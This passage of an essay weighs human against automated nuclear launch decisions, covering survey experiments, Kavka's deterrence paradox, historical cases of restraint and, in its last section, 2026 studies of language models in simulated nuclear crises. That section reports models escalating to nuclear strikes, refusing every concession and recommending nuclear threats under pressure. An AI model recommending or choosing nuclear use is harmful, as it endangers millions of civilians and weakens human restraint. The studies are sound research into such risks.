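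They then read a version with an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO crossed that line. Humans kept control in one form of the threat, while in the other, Russia's AI systems would launch automatically when its early-warning systems detected the forbidden action. Both forms stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and the automated form added that the system was switched on.

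The researchers ran the experiment three times. The first sample was 800 members of the British public in September 2023, each of whom read one of the two explicit threats. The second was about 1,060 members of the public in February 2024. This time the researchers removed sentences stressing that a computer, or Putin, would make the final decision, which made a difference between the threats harder to find. The third was 117 members of parliament in October 2024. Because this sample was small, each MP read both explicit threats, in random order.

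| Effect of automating an explicit threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (38.5% and 39.1%) |
| Willingness to cross Russia's line | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived risk of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (26.3% and 28.2%) |

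The explicit threat often mattered more than whether a human or a machine would carry it out. In the first sample, 35% of participants thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon after the ambiguous warning, compared with 56% after an explicit threat. Support for defending Estonia with missiles and strike aircraft fell from 54% to 45%. Automation added to the effect, with 20% strongly opposed to crossing the line under the automated threat and 10.9% under the human one.

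The MPs' answers are harder to explain, because they were less willing to defy the machine yet did not think it more likely to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar technology that nobody can bargain with, and so preferred the safer course. Or the MPs may have thought that an unprecedented threat would give them a better excuse to voters for backing down. Either could be true, but neither is Schelling's mechanism, in which the threat works because people believe it more. The effect is also small, at 0.18 of a point on the original seven-point scale.

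A hypothetical scenario can show that the wording of a threat changes what people say they would support, but not what a cabinet would do with Russian troops in Estonia, when ministers would have intelligence reports, allies to consult and much more to lose than a survey participant. Participants also read that the automated system was real and running, which would be the hardest thing to establish in practice. The experiment did not test Lowther and McGiffin's claim, because no participant was deciding whether to launch a first strike against a country with a dead hand. Schwartz and Horowitz call the changes "meaningful but modest" and advise NATO countries against automating nuclear launch.

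### Kavka's paradox

Even if automatic retaliation did deter better, it would raise the philosopher Gregory Kavka's question of whether it can be right to commit to a retaliation that it would be wrong to carry out. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), he imagined a superpower that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, because its rival would discover a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill many millions of innocent people and save nobody.

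Kavka called this a special deterrent situation and defined it by four conditions:

1. The defender can probably prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by intending to harm innocent people in return.
2. The intention would very probably prevent the attack.
3. The harms on both sides are enormous, and weighing them with their probabilities strongly favours having the intention.
4. If the attack happened, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

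In such a situation, three plausible claims conflict: that it would be wrong to retaliate, that it is permissible to form the intention to retaliate because nothing else will reliably prevent the attack, and that it is always wrong to intend to do something wrong. Kavka rejected the last claim. An intention usually matters because of the act it leads to, but a deterrent intention also affects the enemy, and if it deters the attack, the retaliation never happens.

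If Kavka is right, a good and rational person cannot sincerely intend to retaliate, because he knows he would have conclusive reasons not to. He would have to make himself a worse person first, or hand the retaliation to somebody or something else. Kavka's examples were people known to be eager to punish and machines programmed to retaliate automatically.

David Gauthier, another philosopher, argued that if it is rational to form the intention, it must also be rational to carry it out. Kavka later replied with a story in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987). Someone offers you a million dollars, payable tomorrow morning, if at midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You have an excellent reason to form the intention, but by the afternoon you have the money and no reason to drink. Deterrence is similar, because the intention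 to retaliate has either prevented an attack or failed to before the time comes to act on it. This is a convincing answer to Gauthier. David Lewis also sides with Kavka in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), arguing that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different actions, so one can be right and the other wrong.

Kavka's book also discusses automatic retaliation. A machine has no intentions. The person who sets it up intends to prevent an attack and, at most, to risk starting a process that ends in retaliation. According to Kavka, this is wrong only if the risk is unjustified, which depends mainly on the possible harms and benefits and their probabilities.

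Gerald Dworkin thought this judged the machine's owner too leniently. He compared a device that can only send incoming missiles back where they came from with one that can send them to any target and whose owner has chosen cities. The two might kill equal numbers of civilians, but the second owner endangers them on purpose, to deter attack. Kavka accepted that this might make the second owner a worse person, but not that he necessarily acted wrongly. Dworkin's distinction is useful for assigning responsibility, because whoever programs a dead hand to hit cities has chosen those victims and cannot describe their deaths as a side effect of self-defence.

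Automatic retaliation therefore need not leave a responsibility gap. The leader who switches the system on knows what it will do and under what conditions, and he is responsible for the result even if he is dead by then. He is also responsible for the risk of a mistake. This is clearest for a system like Perimeter, which followed fixed rules. With a learning system he would know less about the risk, but he would still be to blame for accepting it.

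Kavka's calculation of risk is very demanding, as some invented figures show. Suppose that with humans in control the chance of a nuclear attack is one in 1,000 each year, and that after an attack they would retaliate nine times out of ten. An automatic system always retaliates, and deters so well that the chance of attack falls to one in 1,250. Count the deaths in one country as 1, and assume that a mistaken launch provokes a reply that destroys both countries. The expected deaths per year are then:

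Humans: 0.001 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.0019

Machine: 0.0008 × (1 + 1) = 0.0016, plus 2 × the yearly chance of an extra mistaken launch

The machine saves lives only if that extra chance is below 0.00015 a year, or about one mistaken launch in 6,700 years. No test could show that a system is this reliable if it has never faced a real attack, and nobody knows whether automation would reduce the chance of attack. Whoever switched it on would be gambling without knowing these probabilities.

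On Kavka's view, retaliating against cities is wrong once deterrence has failed. This is another reason to keep a person in the chain, because a duty officer can still refuse. An automatic system removes that possibility, which its advocates see as its main attraction.

The letters of last resort mostly avoid the paradox, which arises only if the enemy is likely to see through a bluff. The letters are sealed and officials will destroy them unopened, so no spy can read them. A prime minister can tell Parliament that she would retaliate while secretly ordering the submarines not to. This weakens deterrence only if enemies come to believe that prime ministers usually give that order.

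The letters do less to improve the moral position of the submarine crews. Kavka noted that if leaders secretly adopted a more humane policy, crews who still expected to carry out the old one would be in the same moral position as before. Lewis wrote that such people did right by agreeing to protect their country, and now stand ready to do a great wrong. A British commander has agreed to obey an order he has not read, and he will learn whether it tells him to kill only if he has to open the letter.

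## Leaders and officers who refused nuclear use: the capacity for restraint

A British submarine commander or a Soviet duty officer in the Perimeter bunker could refuse to fire, but this is a safeguard only if people in such positions sometimes do refuse. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and several American leaders who considered using one left records of why they held back. The case for human control based on restraint depends on how much of this restraint came from horror or moral conviction, and how much from a judgment that nuclear weapons would not help.

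### Tannenwald's claim

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), argues that moral condemnation helps explain why no country has used nuclear weapons since 1945. By "nuclear taboo" she means a shared belief that using them first is forbidden, not just the absence of use.

The usual explanation for non-use is deterrence, the fear that the enemy would strike back. Tannenwald accepts that deterrence kept the United States and the Soviet Union from attacking each other after the late 1950s. But the United States also held back when its enemies had no nuclear weapons, as in Vietnam and Iraq. Britain did not use nuclear weapons against Argentina in 1982, and the Soviet Union did not use them to avoid defeat in Afghanistan. Deterrence also fails to explain why Argentina, North Vietnam and Iraq attacked nuclear-armed states or their forces. Tannenwald suggests that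 they may have counted on the taboo against nuclear use. She argues that no explanation of non-use is complete without the taboo, though she does not claim that it explains most cases.

She reads what officials said to each other in private. If only practical interests mattered, she would expect them to have discussed targets, stocks of bombs and the risk of a wider war. If there was a taboo, she would expect some of them to have said that nuclear use was simply wrong, or complained that other people thought so. A leader who feels the horror himself may hold back even if nobody is watching, but one who only fears other people's horror will be restrained by it only if they know what he is planning and have time to object.

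### Truman after Hiroshima

There was no taboo against using nuclear weapons in 1945. Henry Stimson, the war secretary, later wrote that the atomic bomb had seemed as legitimate as any other explosive weapon. President Truman's first full briefing on it, in April 1945, lasted at most 45 minutes. He had to read a 23-page report and complained that he did not like reading papers. Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* argues, against most scholars, that Truman sincerely but wrongly believed his July 1945 journal entry, which called the target purely military.

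On 10 August, Truman halted the atomic bombing. He told the cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible and that he did not like killing "all those kids", according to the diary of his commerce secretary, Henry Wallace. General Groves and other officers were pressing to use the next bomb, which was on its way. Truman stopped them even though Japan had not surrendered and he had no fear of nuclear retaliation. In December he sent an aide a draft speech that called the bombing a "wholesale slaughter of human beings", and wrote on it "in fear and trembling".

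Despite his reluctance, Truman told the British diplomat John Balfour "sadly" on 14 August, while Japan's formal surrender was still awaited, that he now had no alternative but to order an atomic bomb dropped on Tokyo. The telegram reporting this appears in Unredacted's *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (2017), which notes that no bomb would be ready for another week and that Truman may not have known this. Japan surrendered that day, so nobody can tell whether he would have given the order. This is one diplomat's report of one remark, but it suggests that horror made Truman slower to use the bomb but not unwilling.

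### Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf

When Chinese troops entered the Korean War in late 1950, Truman gave reporters the impression that he was actively considering atomic weapons, and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had military reasons for not using them. They wanted to keep the small stockpile for Europe, saw few useful targets in Korea, and feared that an indecisive atomic attack would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. A State Department official added that the world regarded the bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning".

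During the Korean War, the air force chief dropped the largest conventional bomb in the American arsenal on a dam on the Yalu River, barely marked it, and reported that only nuclear weapons could destroy it. Truman refused to use them, according to Dean Rusk, then a senior State Department official. Truman later recalled that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people in Chinese cities. Even so, in April 1951 his government authorised the commander in Korea, General Matthew Ridgway, to make an atomic strike if China launched a major air attack from outside Korea.

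The military reasons are hard to separate from the moral ones. Officers tended to find suitable targets if they favoured nuclear use and none if they opposed it. Hardly any troops had trained to use nuclear weapons on the battlefield, and Tannenwald traces this partly to Truman's earlier lack of interest in developing them. Dislike of nuclear weapons may therefore have created some of the practical obstacles to using them. But the officers could also have judged the targets before they took sides.

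President Eisenhower, who took office in January 1953, felt little of Truman's horror and wanted to end the war cheaply. He told his advisers that "somehow or other the tabu" would have to be destroyed. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, admitted that the United States could not use an atomic bomb given the state of world opinion. The records of these remarks are the most convincing documents in Tannenwald's article, because the two men resented the norm and, speaking in secret, had no reason to invent it. In May 1953 the National Security Council nevertheless approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the truce talks failed. The norm had at most delayed a nuclear attack until the talks succeeded, within weeks, and removed the reason for one.

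The United States lost the Vietnam War without using nuclear weapons, although small ones could have destroyed ports, bridges and railways. Officials had a practical reason for caution, since an attack on North Vietnam might have brought China into the war. But Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said he had privately advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first, and that both had agreed. At a conference in 1997 he insisted that the reasons had been military and moral and had nothing to do with world opinion. Tannenwald doubts that world opinion played no part, given how much it influenced the rest of the war.

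Samuel Cohen was a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Pentagon. In 1965 he described to State Department planners hypothetical weapons that would use a nuclear explosion to propel metal projectiles, so that the target would suffer only conventional damage. The planners rejected them all, even a version in which the explosion would take place in the United States. If they had been weighing only the harm to people in Vietnam, they would have had less reason to object to a weapon that did no nuclear damage there.

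President Nixon had no such scruples. In 1969 his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, helped draw up Duck Hook, a plan for a massive attack on North Vietnam that might have included nuclear strikes on its supply routes. Nixon cancelled it after huge antiwar protests in October. He had been drawn to an earlier proposal to deliver a knockout blow by using nuclear weapons or bombing North Vietnam's dikes, but he foresaw the outcry and wrote that he could not allow "my heart to rule my head". Kissinger later denied that the government had ever considered nuclear use in a concrete crisis, which Tannenwald thinks is an overstatement.

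By the 1991 war against Iraq, American officials hardly discussed using nuclear weapons. General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the defence secretary that they should not even think about it. President George H. W. Bush had decided in December 1990 not to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical weapons. But American and allied ships in the Gulf carried nearly a thousand nuclear weapons, and officials hinted publicly that they might use them. The case is a weak test of the taboo, because the coalition could win without nuclear weapons.

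The same war shows a limit of the taboo, since a leader who is horrified by nuclear weapons can still accept mass death. Coalition bombing destroyed Iraq's electricity and water systems, and very many civilians then died of disease and shortages. Tannenwald thinks the taboo may have drawn attention away from such harm by making all other weapons seem acceptable.

### Other explanations

The lack of military need explains well why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in the Gulf War, and partly explains why it did not use them in Korea. It explains Vietnam less well, because the Joint Chiefs thought nuclear weapons would be useful there if China intervened. Tannenwald replies that good conventional alternatives existed in 1991 partly because governments had spent decades looking for ways to avoid nuclear use. That is reasonable, but fear of Soviet retaliation would also have led them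 to look for alternatives.

A sceptic can accept that a norm against nuclear use exists but deny that it rests on morality. As Tannenwald acknowledged in a later article, nobody can defend a country against nuclear weapons, so even selfish states would benefit from a convention against using them.

The political scientist T. V. Paul calls non-use a "tradition", which is weaker than a taboo. Leaders follow a tradition partly to protect their reputation and avoid setting a precedent, and they may abandon it if the stakes are high enough. *Containing the Atom*, an essay on the American official Paul Nitze, describes how such a tradition makes it harder to decide to use nuclear weapons without ruling it out. "Tradition" fits the documents better than "taboo" does. Four days after he stopped the bombing, Truman spoke of bombing Tokyo, and his government gave Ridgway conditional authority. Tannenwald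 herself thought that the norm was not yet a taboo in the 1950s and not fully robust in the 1990s.

The tradition of not using nuclear weapons is a reason to keep people in the decision, but only if they know its history and care that they would be the first to break the tradition.

### The submarine B-59

The most famous story of an individual preventing nuclear use comes from the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines sailed for Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. According to the National Security Archive (2012), the captains had oral instructions to fire it if an American attack holed the hull. The submarines were not designed for warm seas, and one officer's diary describes the heat, the lack of fresh air, and men losing a third of their weight.

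On 27 October American destroyers surrounded one of the Soviet submarines, B-59, and dropped small practice depth charges to signal that it should surface. Three days earlier Washington had sent Moscow a notice explaining the signal. The Soviet captains later said they had never received it, although Peace News reports that it had reached B-59.

*U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) summarises the best-known account, by Vadim Orlov, a radio intelligence officer on board. In Orlov's account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, exhausted and unable to contact Moscow, ordered the crew to make the nuclear torpedo ready and shouted that they would die but sink the Americans. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer in the four submarines' brigade, calmed him down, and they decided to surface. The captains of the other submarines did not believe that Savitsky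 had given such an order.

Ryurik Ketov, one of those captains, later gave a different account, which the National Security Archive (2022) published. In his version, the danger came after B-59 had surfaced. American aircraft flew 20 or 30 metres above its tower with searchlights on, firing cannon alongside. Savitsky thought the war had begun and ordered the crew to dive urgently and prepare the nuclear torpedo. A signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, which slowed Savitsky's descent. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and called him back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

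That officer, Anatoly Leonenko, also remembered the blocked stairway. Peace News, which retells his account from a book by the historian Serhii Plokhy, suggests that Savitsky may have called for the torpedo twice, once underwater and once on the surface. It also reports that Savitsky needed the consent of Arkhipov and the political officer to fire.

None of the men who gave these accounts witnessed the exchange on the tower. Savitsky had died by the time the story came out. Arkhipov described the events in public only once, at a conference in Moscow in 1997. He was angry that a journalist had revealed the incident, and he mentioned neither the nuclear torpedo nor his own part in it. He did say that a captain blinded by the lights could have dived without thinking, and that once the submarine was under water nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been firing at it or past it. "That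 is war," he said. Isachenkov's Associated Press report *Book reveals harrowing moments in missile crisis* credits Savitsky with controlling his own anger.

Savitsky probably did call for the nuclear torpedo, since several crew members remembered it, and Arkhipov probably helped to stop him. It is much less clear that nuclear war would otherwise have followed, as the popular version assumes, because the torpedo crew still had to receive the order and carry it out. But Burr and Blanton think the United States would have answered a nuclear torpedo with nuclear weapons.

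### Doubting an attack and refusing to fire

If Ketov was right, Arkhipov recognized, as Petrov did in 1983, that an apparent attack was not one. Orlov's account does not include Arkhipov's arguments. Arkhipov is still a better example of restraint than Petrov, because he had to dissuade a man who wanted to fire. But no source records him objecting to nuclear weapons as such, and his remark about war hardly suggests that he would have blamed a captain for firing during a real attack.

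Another of the four captains, Nikolai Shumkov of the submarine B-130, held back because he was afraid of dying. He ordered his torpedoes prepared, including the nuclear one, to impress the political officer on board. He then told his subordinates that he had no intention of firing the nuclear torpedo, "because we would go up with it if we did". Fear is part of the human capacity for restraint, but this fear would not have protected anyone from a weapon that he could fire from a safe distance.

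Truman's decision of 10 August 1945 is the clearest case of refusal because he knew that the war was real, that the weapon worked, and that he had the authority to use it.

Better sensors could replace someone who refused only because they thought the alarm was false, but not someone who would have refused even if it were true. These two people also need different information. Petrov needed to know about missiles and satellites, whereas Truman's reaction depended on knowing who had died.

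No officer in these cases received a valid order to launch a nuclear weapon and refused it on moral grounds. The strongest evidence for refusal comes from political leaders, while the officers' cases are most useful as evidence that people can catch mistakes.

### What people choose in surveys and wargames

Experiments with the public give less reason for confidence. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) found that Americans had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons. Participants read about a terrorist laboratory in Syria that was making a nuclear bomb, and chose between a conventional and a nuclear strike that would kill the same number of civilians. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when it was twice as likely to succeed. People who opposed it worried mainly that it would encourage others to use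 nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies, a concern closer to Paul's tradition of non-use than to a taboo.

Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino followed this with *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), whose scenario resembled the choice in 1945. In it, the United States was at war with Iran and could continue a ground invasion in which 20,000 American soldiers would die or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. About 59% of participants approved of a bombing that would kill 100,000 civilians. Approval was about the same in another group, which considered a bombing that would kill two million.

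These results undercut the idea that ordinary people instinctively recoil from nuclear use. They also conflict with older polls that Tannenwald cites, in which most Americans since 1954 had opposed using nuclear weapons first. People probably reject nuclear use in general but accept it when a scenario offers a benefit. However, unlike leaders making a real decision, participants knew the odds of success or the number of deaths in advance, had no allies to answer to, and killed nobody by choosing. Multiplying the deaths by twenty barely changed their answers, so perhaps the numbers meant little to them. Truman had far more information, and Wallace recorded him speaking of children.

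Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) examines about two dozen political and military wargames that the American government ran between the late 1950s and the early 1970s, with officials and experts as players. The players were much more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than the public in the later surveys. They may have been more cautious because they understood escalation better or because colleagues were watching, and both reasons would apply to real advisers too. But they were Americans of one generation, and no lives were at stake. Most groups also held back in the hacking wargames by Schneider and colleagues, but enough launched to worry anyone relying on human restraint.

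In *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse* (2025), Colleen Larkin and Stacie Goddard point out that the nuclear taboo competes with other moral norms. Someone could argue that a small, precise nuclear weapon would kill fewer people than a long conventional battle, and a conscientious person might accept the argument. They also cite research in which participants who learned more about the legal consequences of nuclear use seemed to give more weight to humanitarian concerns. What a decision-maker hears just before choosing may therefore affect how much restraint he shows.

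### What this reason requires

If restraint is the reason for having a human decide, that person must be able to stop the order by refusing. Truman could, because he had required his own permission for every further bomb. The person deciding must also know that people will die, and roughly who they are. Truman did not fully know this in July, when he believed the targets were military, and his journal entry from that month shows none of the revulsion he expressed on 10 August.

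Nominal approval does not preserve the capacity for restraint. A leader with no practical freedom to reject a recommendation cannot act on his horror, however strongly he feels it. He may not even feel horror if he sees a ranked list of options, because a target number and a probability of success give him little to be horrified by. The surveys suggest that adding a casualty figure would not help much. To preserve this reason for having a human decide, planners would have to show the leader what an attack would do to a particular city long before a crisis, since a six-minute conference leaves no time for it.

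Time also lets other people's horror reach a leader. Dulles and Nixon held back largely because of that horror, which reached them over weeks or months through allies, newspapers, protests and their own officials. In a rapid launch, nobody outside the conference would know about the decision until it was over, so a leader without scruples of his own would have almost nothing to restrain him.

The historical record supports relying on leaders for restraint more than on the crews who would carry out a launch. A president has the authority to decline to use nuclear weapons, but a crew can refuse a valid order only by disobeying. The crew's ability to refuse is still worth preserving as a last resort.

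### When passion favours use

Emotion can also push people towards nuclear use. Savitsky moved to use the torpedo in a rage. Nixon wanted the knockout blow emotionally, and only his reasoning held him back. In the alarm that Robert Gates described, Zbigniew Brzezinski was convinced within minutes that the United States must hit back. A machine would not have felt Savitsky's anger, so someone who has read only about B-59 might prefer one.

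The objection is right about people, but that does not mean a machine would hold back. Language models have sometimes chosen nuclear use in simulated crises. More usefully, launch rules can treat the two kinds of emotion differently. If several people must all agree to fire, anger leads to a launch only if it takes hold of all of them, while one person's horror or doubt is enough to prevent it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one officer in ten would panic in a crisis and want to fire. If three officers must agree to fire, and they react independently, all three would want to fire in one crisis in a thousand. The same rule makes justified retaliation less certain. If each officer would carry out a valid order nine times in ten, all three would do so only 73% of the time.

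Independence matters as much here as it did for the warning sensors. Three officers in the same overheated submarine, with the same explosions around them, might well panic together. In Ketov's account, Arkhipov was useful largely because he was still on the tower and could see the signal lamp when Savitsky had turned to go below.

Under sole authority, an American president's anger is enough to start the process, and the only veto is his own restraint.

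## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A president's restraint counts for less if the advice he receives already favours a strike. Three studies from 2026 tested what large language models (LLMs) choose or recommend in invented nuclear crises. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the only model tested in all three, almost never picked a nuclear strike in one study and picked one nearly every time in another, so each test's setup matters as much as the strike totals.

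### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne had GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the other two models and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two states loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has better technology and more warheads, while the other has a far larger army and a leader who likes taking risks.

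On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from a ladder of 30 options that Payne adapted from the strategist Herman Kahn, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population.

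Payne also built accidents into the simulation. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear end of the ladder, even announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the program would replace it with an action up to three steps higher. Only the side whose action was replaced learned that it was an accident.

In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning a strike on a military target. In 76%, at least one side reached the level of threatening the enemy's cities. A full strategic attack happened only three times. Two of these came from GPT-5.2, but in both cases it had chosen a lower level and the accident rule raised it to a full attack. Gemini deliberately chose the third, on the fourth turn of a game whose instructions included a warning that the enemy was about to strike first.

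The 95% figure may somewhat overstate nuclear use. Payne counts every action from tactical use upwards, but two of the higher steps on his ladder are threats against cities, so the count can include a side that had fired no nuclear weapons. Accidents may also have pushed some sides past the tactical-use threshold.

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. No model chose any of them during the tournament, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting positions, which made up about 7% of choices. Opponents de-escalated less than a fifth of the time after a nuclear strike.

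GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the circumstances. In games without a deadline, it reached the tactical level 17% of the time and lost every game against the other two models. In games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it reached that level every time and won three-quarters of them. One of these games was a race for mineral deposits, in which the side holding more territory after 15 turns would take everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and used a nuclear weapon, explaining that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with.

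### Missing fear or a short record

The models' written reasoning contained little sign of revulsion. Claude and Gemini typically discussed nuclear strikes as a means of applying pressure. GPT-5.2 tried to limit its strikes to military targets. Payne takes this as evidence of some norm against unrestricted nuclear war, but not of horror.

One explanation he gives is that the models lack human fear. If the nuclear taboo rests partly on pictures of Hiroshima and the dread they cause, a system that handles nuclear war as an abstract problem may not acquire that taboo. He also mentions that the models were trained on a lot of Cold War writing that treats small nuclear weapons as usable.

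Payne's other explanation is that human restraint may look stronger than it is, because every crisis between great powers so far has ended without nuclear use. He calls this survivorship bias. Nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years, and he suggests that the taboo might break under pressure that leaders have not yet faced.

The name does not fit perfectly. A large nuclear war might leave nobody to study it, but one bomb on a Korean airfield would have left plenty of historians, so we can learn something from the fact that no such bomb fell. The sound part of the argument is that the sample is small. Suppose, for illustration, that ten crises since 1945 carried a real risk of nuclear use. Even if the risk had been 26% each time, the chance of getting through all ten without a strike would still be about 5% (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The record therefore cannot rule out a risk that most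 people would find horrifying.

If human restraint is weaker than it seems, that is a reason to worry about people as well as the models. Officials and experts in the American government's Cold War wargames held back more than these models did, but nobody has had such people play Payne's game under his rules, so the comparison is rough.

### One decision at a time

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked language models for advice on single decisions. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, and the company Scale AI. They used 151 scenarios, of which 76 dealt with escalation in a crisis and the rest with arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which real country was making the decision and adding sentences that raised the pressure.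 Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and four Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3.

In one of the escalation scenarios, China has destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal with conventional weapons. The model advises the United States and can recommend that it avoid escalation, threaten further conventional strikes, start a conventional offensive, threaten nuclear use, or launch a nuclear first strike.

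Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers to the escalation questions recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use, and nearly all of these recommended threats. No model recommended using a nuclear weapon in 2% or more of its answers, and Claude never did. Jensen and colleagues consider this consistent with the nuclear taboo, but worry that tools that suggest nuclear threats so readily could help make such threats seem normal.

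The advice also varied by country. When advising North Korea, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers on average, compared with about 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. The effect of wording is harder to defend. Adding sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that some officials favoured a strategic strike raised the rate by four to eight percentage points for three of the eight models, although the underlying events had not changed.

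When the researchers asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in at least one answer and a non-nuclear option in another. A president's staff who asked such a model once would not know whether its answer was typical. The researchers had set the models to vary their output, as is common in ordinary use, and a stricter setting would probably have produced more agreement. More agreement would not necessarily mean more caution, since Gemini, the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios, also recommended nuclear use most often.

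### Why the two studies differ

Payne reports that nearly every game included nuclear use at least once, while Jensen and colleagues report nuclear use in under 2% of all answers. Part of the difference comes from counting games in one case and answers in the other. If each side chose a strike on only 2% of its turns, independently each time, a game of 16 turns would have 32 chances for a strike and a 48% probability of at least one.

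Payne's data give a rough rate of nuclear use per choice. The models chose an action at the tactical level or above 28 times before the final turn of a game, which is about 4% of the roughly 650 choices in the tournament. This count omits final turns, but even if both sides had gone nuclear at the end of every game, the share would be only about 11%. The models in the tournament were therefore more willing to go nuclear than those in the benchmark, but the gap is much smaller than the headline figures suggest.

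Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the incentives. In Payne's game, the side that escalated further usually took territory from the other, and territory decided who won. Threats against cities counted for little until somebody had used a nuclear weapon, so the rules rewarded nuclear use. The instructions for one scenario stated that "success requires decisive nuclear action". Those for another mentioned the nuclear taboo but added that "all options must be considered" when national survival was at stake. The benchmark had no score, so recommending a strike brought no advantage.

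In a long contest, each side also has past insults and lost ground to respond to, and a forecast that its opponent is about to do something worse. A single question leaves out this history and forecast, but it also leaves out the ways people avoid a bad choice. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their options did not include consulting an ally, sending a private message or asking for more information.

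In a game about the credibility of an alliance, Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond hinting at nuclear use, so Payne's rules did not dictate his results. But none of the three models in the tournament held to a refusal once the rules penalized refusing, which is when restraint would matter most.

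Two earlier studies had found a tendency to escalate, according to Jensen and colleagues. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models run invented nations and saw sudden escalation with no reliable pattern, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a wargame about a conflict between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts. This is the most direct comparison with people, but the game had no nuclear options, so it gives little evidence about whether the experts would have been more reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

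### Reasoning in Japanese

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested whether language affects a model's restraint. Two invented nations compete for a resource, and only one has nuclear weapons. Touchent fixed the first nine rounds in advance, and the model advises the nuclear-armed side in the tenth and last. A launch destroys the other nation, which cannot retaliate, and wins the game. The instructions do not mention civilians or morality, and they state that the model's leaders expect it to win.

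Nine models played this round 30 times in each combination of four languages and three situations: losing badly, level, and already winning. When it was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of its English runs and none of its Japanese runs. When the sides were level, it launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese runs. The gap was much smaller when launching was the only way to avoid defeat, at 97% in English and 90% in Japanese. But Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model, launched in 90% of English runs and 43% of Japanese runs in that same situation. Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese when it was winning.

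The effect seems to depend more on the language the model reasons in than on the language of the prompt. When Touchent gave Claude Sonnet an English prompt and told it to write its analysis in Japanese, launches fell from 93% to 37%. With a Japanese prompt and English analysis, the launch rate was 80%. The Japanese answers often included points missing from the prompt. In one, Opus faced certain defeat and wrote that launching would wipe out the other nation's civilians and cross a moral line, and that it accepted losing.

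Touchent suggests that the models absorbed these associations from Japanese writing about the atomic bombings. Japanese has a prefix for things the bomb irradiated, which people attach to words for survivors, pianos, streetcars and trees, and English has no equivalent. The explanation is plausible but untested, because the companies do not publish their training data. Claude Opus translated the prompts and may have changed their tone in ways that affected the results. If Touchent is right, a model's restraint comes largely from the human writing it learned from, including writing by survivors of a nuclear attack.

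Moral terms were also associated with restraint in the English runs. When Claude Sonnet was already winning, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs whose reasoning contained moral terms and in 11 of the 17 runs without them. Touchent does not claim that the moral terms caused the restraint, since the model produces the reasoning and the decision together.

Five of the nine models, GPT-5.2 among them, launched in most or all runs whatever the language, so Japanese did not create restraint where there was none in English. Here is how often GPT-5.2 went nuclear in all three studies:

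| Setting | GPT-5.2 and nuclear use |
|---|---|
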